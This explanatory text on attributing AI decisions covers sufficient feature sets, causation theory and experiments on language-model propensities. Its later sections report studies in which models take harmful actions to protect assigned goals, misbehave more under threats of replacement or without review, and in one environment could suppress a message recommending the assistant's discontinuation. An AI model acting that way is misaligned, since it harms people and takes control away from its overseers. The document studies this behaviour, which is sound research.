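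Real models can have many such sets. Ignatiev and colleagues listed all of them for models built from many small decision trees, on six public datasets. Depending on the dataset, a decision had an average of 2.0 to 66.8 minimal flipping sets, and the sets had an average size of 1.4 to 3.6 features. German credit data had the most sets per decision, so reporting only one smallest flip there would leave out about 65 others on average.

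They also trained a model to tell real handwritten digits from artificial ones. For one real 6, changing a single pixel near the edge flipped the answer, apparently because the generator that made the artificial digits tended to leave grey pixels there. Some pixels in the middle also mattered, but only when two of them changed together. A search for the fewest changed pixels would have found the model's shortcut at the edge but missed the pairs in the middle.

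Even a complete list of sets shows only what the decision is sensitive to. The first bank's unused staff-code field, for example, counts as relevant to a refusal. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, point out that the standard definitions suit features that vary independently, and that ignoring constraints between features can produce very many redundant sufficient sets. Their alternatives account for these constraints and can work from a sample of cases instead of every possible input. If the staff-code field were blank in every sampled case, it would not appear in any minimal set.

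### Turning the sets into scores

SHAP can give a misleading summary of all these sets. It tests each feature with and without the others, but it normally works with the policy's average output, and Létoffé and colleagues show that this can hide the only relevant feature. In one of their examples, the output is 1 whenever feature 1 is present. When feature 1 is absent, the output is 1.5 if feature 2 is present and −0.5 if it isn't. For an input with both features, feature 1 fixes the output by itself and feature 2 is irrelevant, yet SHAP gives feature 1 a score of 0 and feature 2 a score of 0.25.

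They propose corrected scores based on sufficient sets. A simple version gives a set of features the value 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it isn't, then averages each feature's contribution over every order of adding the features. The guarantor gets 2/3, and income and job get 1/6 each. All three features now have nonzero scores, but the scores don't show that income and job are sufficient only together.

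### When an outcome has more than one cause

Philosophers of causation call an outcome overdetermined when it has several causes, each of them enough to produce it. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the example of a dry forest where lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, either of which would have burned it down. Under the standard legal test, the lightning is a cause only if the fire would not have happened but for the lightning. The fire would have happened without the lightning, and also without the match, so neither counts as a cause under the test.

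Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* handles this with a definition of cause, from 2001 and revised in 2005, that lets the investigator suppose nobody dropped a match. The lightning then makes the difference, so it counts as a cause, and the match counts by the same reasoning. Income, job and guarantor each count as a cause of the loan too.

Halpern's 2015 version is stricter, allowing the investigator to hold other facts at their actual values but not to change them. The lightning and the match are then two parts of a single cause. When a policy's input features do not affect one another and the causal model has no intermediate variables, the causes under this definition are exactly the minimal flipping sets. A relevant feature is then all or part of a cause. Richard Wright's legal test similarly defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. *Defaults and Normality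 in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) gives conditions under which a version of that test agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition.

Halpern also applies the formula "(A and B) or C" to a prisoner who dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots. If A loads B's gun but only C shoots, C's shot causes the death and A's loading is not part of the cause. Similarly, for an applicant with a high income, a guarantor and a new job, only the guarantor matters. The reasons that matter can therefore change from one input to another under the same rule.

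Testing inputs also can't reveal whether a backup reason contributed to a decision or was merely available. In another of Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Either throw alone would have broken the bottle, but only Suzy's did. Halpern distinguishes the throws by adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle. A loan officer who approves anyone with a guarantor and reads no further makes the same decisions as one who checks everything, so only observing the officer at work would show that income and job played no part. For a network, the equivalent is intervening on its internal state.

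Internal tests can also miss backup causes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that switching off one part of a network at a time will systematically miss parts that can each produce the behaviour alone. The CoinRun agent had a partial backup, since it still avoided many buzzsaws after researchers disabled one internal pattern that detected them.

Mueller adds that when B depends on A and C depends on B, C may still not depend on A. Suppose a hiker sees a boulder rolling down, ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Researchers who keep only the parts of a network that change its output can therefore miss earlier parts that affect the ones they keep. In Pythia 70M, a small language model, a feature for continuing a sequence of numbers seemed to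 have no source. Mueller measured what changed that feature, rather than what changed the final output, and found earlier features for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, and then for increasing sequences.

### An email with several reasons behind it

The funding-email case from Singh and colleagues shows how backup reasons can affect a language model. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment for a company in Myanmar. The files included a legal review revealing that the company's main client used the product to monitor and target an ethnic minority. Kimi disclosed the problem in the email in 65% of runs. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something harmless, the rate fell to 0%, but that edit removed every reason for concern at once.

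More specific edits had smaller effects. The table gives the disclosure rate after each one.

| Edit | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Mention of an unsupervised workflow removed | 51% |
| Investors described as facing no risk | 54% |
| Legal assessment added | 56% |
| Company moved from Myanmar to Sweden | 59% |
| Several main reasons removed together | about 3% |

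Singh and colleagues conclude that ethical concern was the strongest motive for disclosure, but that several others contributed. Removing the ethical content was the only single edit in the table that brought the disclosure rate below half, and the rate was still high at 35%.

The country looks unimportant here, since the drop of six points could be chance. But it mattered more in a version where the researchers had already removed several other reasons. There they also tried removing a cue that the company was misrepresenting its business:

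| | Myanmar | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Cue about misrepresentation present | 18% | 13% |
| Cue removed | 19% | 3% |

Removing only the cue had no effect on disclosures, and changing only the country had little. Doing both nearly ended them. This fits the pattern of two reasons that back each other up, except that the outcome here is a rate instead of a yes-or-no decision.

The recipient of the email mattered even more than the ethical content. When the surveillance material stayed the same, Kimi disclosed the problem in 88% of emails to the board, 65% to new investors and 56% to a company considering a takeover. The rate was 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator, 16% for an internal newsletter and 11% for landlords. Singh and colleagues infer that Kimi was mainly protecting people who might lose money by acting on incomplete information, because a purely ethical objection should have produced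 more even rates.

That fits a joint reason, in which Kimi discloses when the facts are troubling and the reader has a stake in them. But a warning about surveillance may also just seem out of place in a letter to a landlord. When the researchers asked about 70 of the disclosures to investors, Kimi chose protecting the recipient over holding the company to account every time, but this was a forced choice made afterwards.

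The effect of an edit also varied between scenarios, which a single number for "the effect of legality" would hide. When the surveillance helped to relocate people for infrastructure, a general assurance that everything was lawful cut the disclosure rate from 62% to 33%. When the company was looking for new nicotine users among young adults, legal assessments lowered the rate by at most nine points, from 75% to 66%.

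### Varying many factors at random

Testing every combination of reasons soon becomes impossible, but changing many factors at random can still reveal backups. Suppose half of the second bank's applicants have a high income, half have a steady job and half have a guarantor, each independently of the others. The bank lends to 75% of those with a high income and 50% of those without, and the figures for a steady job are the same. It lends to everyone with a guarantor and to 25% of those without. All three reasons now show up because some applicants lack the backups, whereas changing one feature at a time revealed none of them for the applicant who had all three.

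Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, applied this idea to language models at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI. They built 11 environments in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could suppress a message recommending that the assistant be discontinued. They varied 12 factors independently and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

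They classed six of the factors as strategic because these should affect whether misbehaviour serves a goal:

- whether the model had a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicted with what the humans wanted
- whether the model faced a threat such as replacement
- whether humans would review its actions
- whether misbehaving would achieve anything
- whether its reasoning was private

The other six were instructions against misaligned behaviour, instructions about acting independently, instructions about how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the name of the tag around the model's reasoning. Some factors had up to eight versions, so a full set would contain more than seven million combinations for each model in each environment.

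To estimate each factor's effect from a sample of these, Järviniemi and colleagues used a logistic model. For a given model and environment, the probability of misbehaviour is

1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂))),

where b sets the base rate and cᵢ(Fᵢ) is the contribution of factor i at its current setting. Each contribution multiplies the odds of misbehaviour, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 33% to 50% both roughly double the odds, so they count as about the same effect.

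They then measured how much of the models' behaviour the strategic factors explained. Let A be the improvement in fit from adding only the strategic factors to the base rates, B the improvement from adding only the others, and C the improvement from adding all 12. The strategic share is

(A + C − B) / 2C.

The strategic factors' share is the average of what they explain alone and what they add once the other factors are included. It was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data, and slightly over half overall.

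UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, calls the two groups' contributions somewhat arbitrary because a different choice of factors might have produced a different split. Järviniemi and colleagues also describe the label "strategic" as a judgement call. Including more trivial factors, or a more dramatic threat, could change the split even if the models stayed the same.

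Stated goals and goal conflicts each multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by roughly 1.5. When either factor had a clear effect within a single model or environment, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Instructions against misaligned behaviour and instructions about independence also had large effects. Whether misbehaving would achieve anything made little difference, which the researchers take as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences. An agent that acts for the sake of an outcome should stop when the action can't produce it. But the researchers often made this factor subtle, and they don't know whether the models noticed it.

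Random variation makes backups detectable, but the logistic model doesn't identify them as backups because it assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other factors are. In the funding-email case, moving the company to Sweden multiplied the odds of disclosure by 0.68 while the cue about misrepresentation was present. With the cue removed, the same multiplier would have produced a disclosure rate of about 14%, but the actual rate was 3%. Adding terms for pairs of factors could capture this difference, but would require more data. Larger groups of backups are even harder to detect. If five reasons are each enough alone and each is present half of the time, any one of them changes the decision only when the other four are absent, which happens in one sample in 16.

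### Weighing a goal against a harm

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) tested whether two kinds of reason combine additively in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open model, 252 conflicts made from 14 goals and 18 harms. In each conflict, the model answered with a single letter to choose between doing the harm and losing the goal. The margin here is the model's score for the harmful answer minus its score for refusing.

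They measured the importance of the goals and the severity of the harms separately, by asking the model to compare two goals or two harms at a time. Each goal i received a number uᵢ, chosen so that

1 / (1 + exp(uⱼ − uᵢ))

was close to the probability that the model judged losing goal i worse than losing goal j. They rated the harms in the same way. The resulting order agreed with the model's preference in 99% of pairs of goals and 98% of pairs of harms. They then predicted the margin in each conflict as

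a constant + β₁ × importance of the goal − β₂ × severity of the harm.

In this formula, making a harm one unit more severe has the same effect as making the goal β₂/β₁ units less important. The table shows how much of the margin's variation several versions of the model explained on held-out conflicts.

| Prediction from | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Importance of the goal only | 23.4% |
| Severity of the harm only | 30.2% |
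| Both added together | 55.8% |
| Both, with an interaction between them | 59.2% |
| A separate effect for every goal and every harm | 81.0% |
| Separate effects, with an interaction | 88.8% |

The simple sum predicted almost as well for goals or harms that the researchers had left out entirely, explaining 54.4% and 55.7% of the variation. This is a good result for a formula with three fitted numbers, because its ratings came from comparisons that never paired a goal with a harm.

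The interaction added little, so a goal mostly shifted the choice by a similar amount whatever the harm. The delivery robot was different because no saving could override its safety rule. The formula's errors came mostly from particular goals and harms that influenced the choice more or less than their ratings implied. But one-letter answers from a single model are narrow evidence, and the remaining interaction means that some conflicts may be exceptions.

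### Factors that nobody varied

A complete list of sufficient sets covers only the features that the researcher lets vary. In one 2019 experiment, Ignatiev and colleagues studied a network that distinguishes 5s from 6s, and let only 20 pixels in a picture of a 5 change. The network always answered "5" if at least one of the 20 was black, and its answer changed only when all of them were white. Each of those pixels is sufficient only because the rest of the picture stayed the same.

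Random variation has the same limit. The obvious factors to vary in Jaipersaud and Creager's conflicts include the goals and the harms, but the form of the answer also mattered a lot, and someone who kept it fixed would have missed its effect. When they put 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios, the model took the harmful action in 47.8% of responses if it described its next step in a sentence, and in 73.8% if it had to issue a command to a tool.

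The way researchers build a scenario can also create a false effect. Järviniemi and colleagues saw almost no misbehaviour at first, so they adjusted their environments until some appeared. If researchers do this with a scenario that contains a threat, they may end up with wording that produces misbehaviour only in that exact version. Removing the threat would then lower the rate of misbehaviour even if the model didn't care about the threat. To reduce this problem, the team tested random combinations of factors on randomly chosen models while making its adjustments. Its environments were still unusual, and some models wrote that they were being tested.

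A well-measured effect can also have several explanations. Goal conflict had an especially large effect on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models in an environment where a user asked for an urgent email about buying computer chips. The models practically always sent the email when there was no conflict, but often failed to when there was one, which counted as misbehaviour. In the transcripts, though, they asked the user for clarification, which may just be a sensible response to a tense situation. UK AISI suggests that effects like this could also arise because a model is pursuing its own goal against the humans, or because the conflict draws its attention to the opportunity to misbehave.

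A low rate of harmful action is ambiguous too, because it may not reflect restraint. In Jaipersaud and Creager's most realistic environment, where the model had to find the relevant facts in a mailbox, it took the harmful action in only 2.8% of runs. In 84% of runs, it neither took the harmful action nor refused it. When the prompt laid out the same facts and said that only the harmful action would save the goal, the model took that action in 45.3% of runs.
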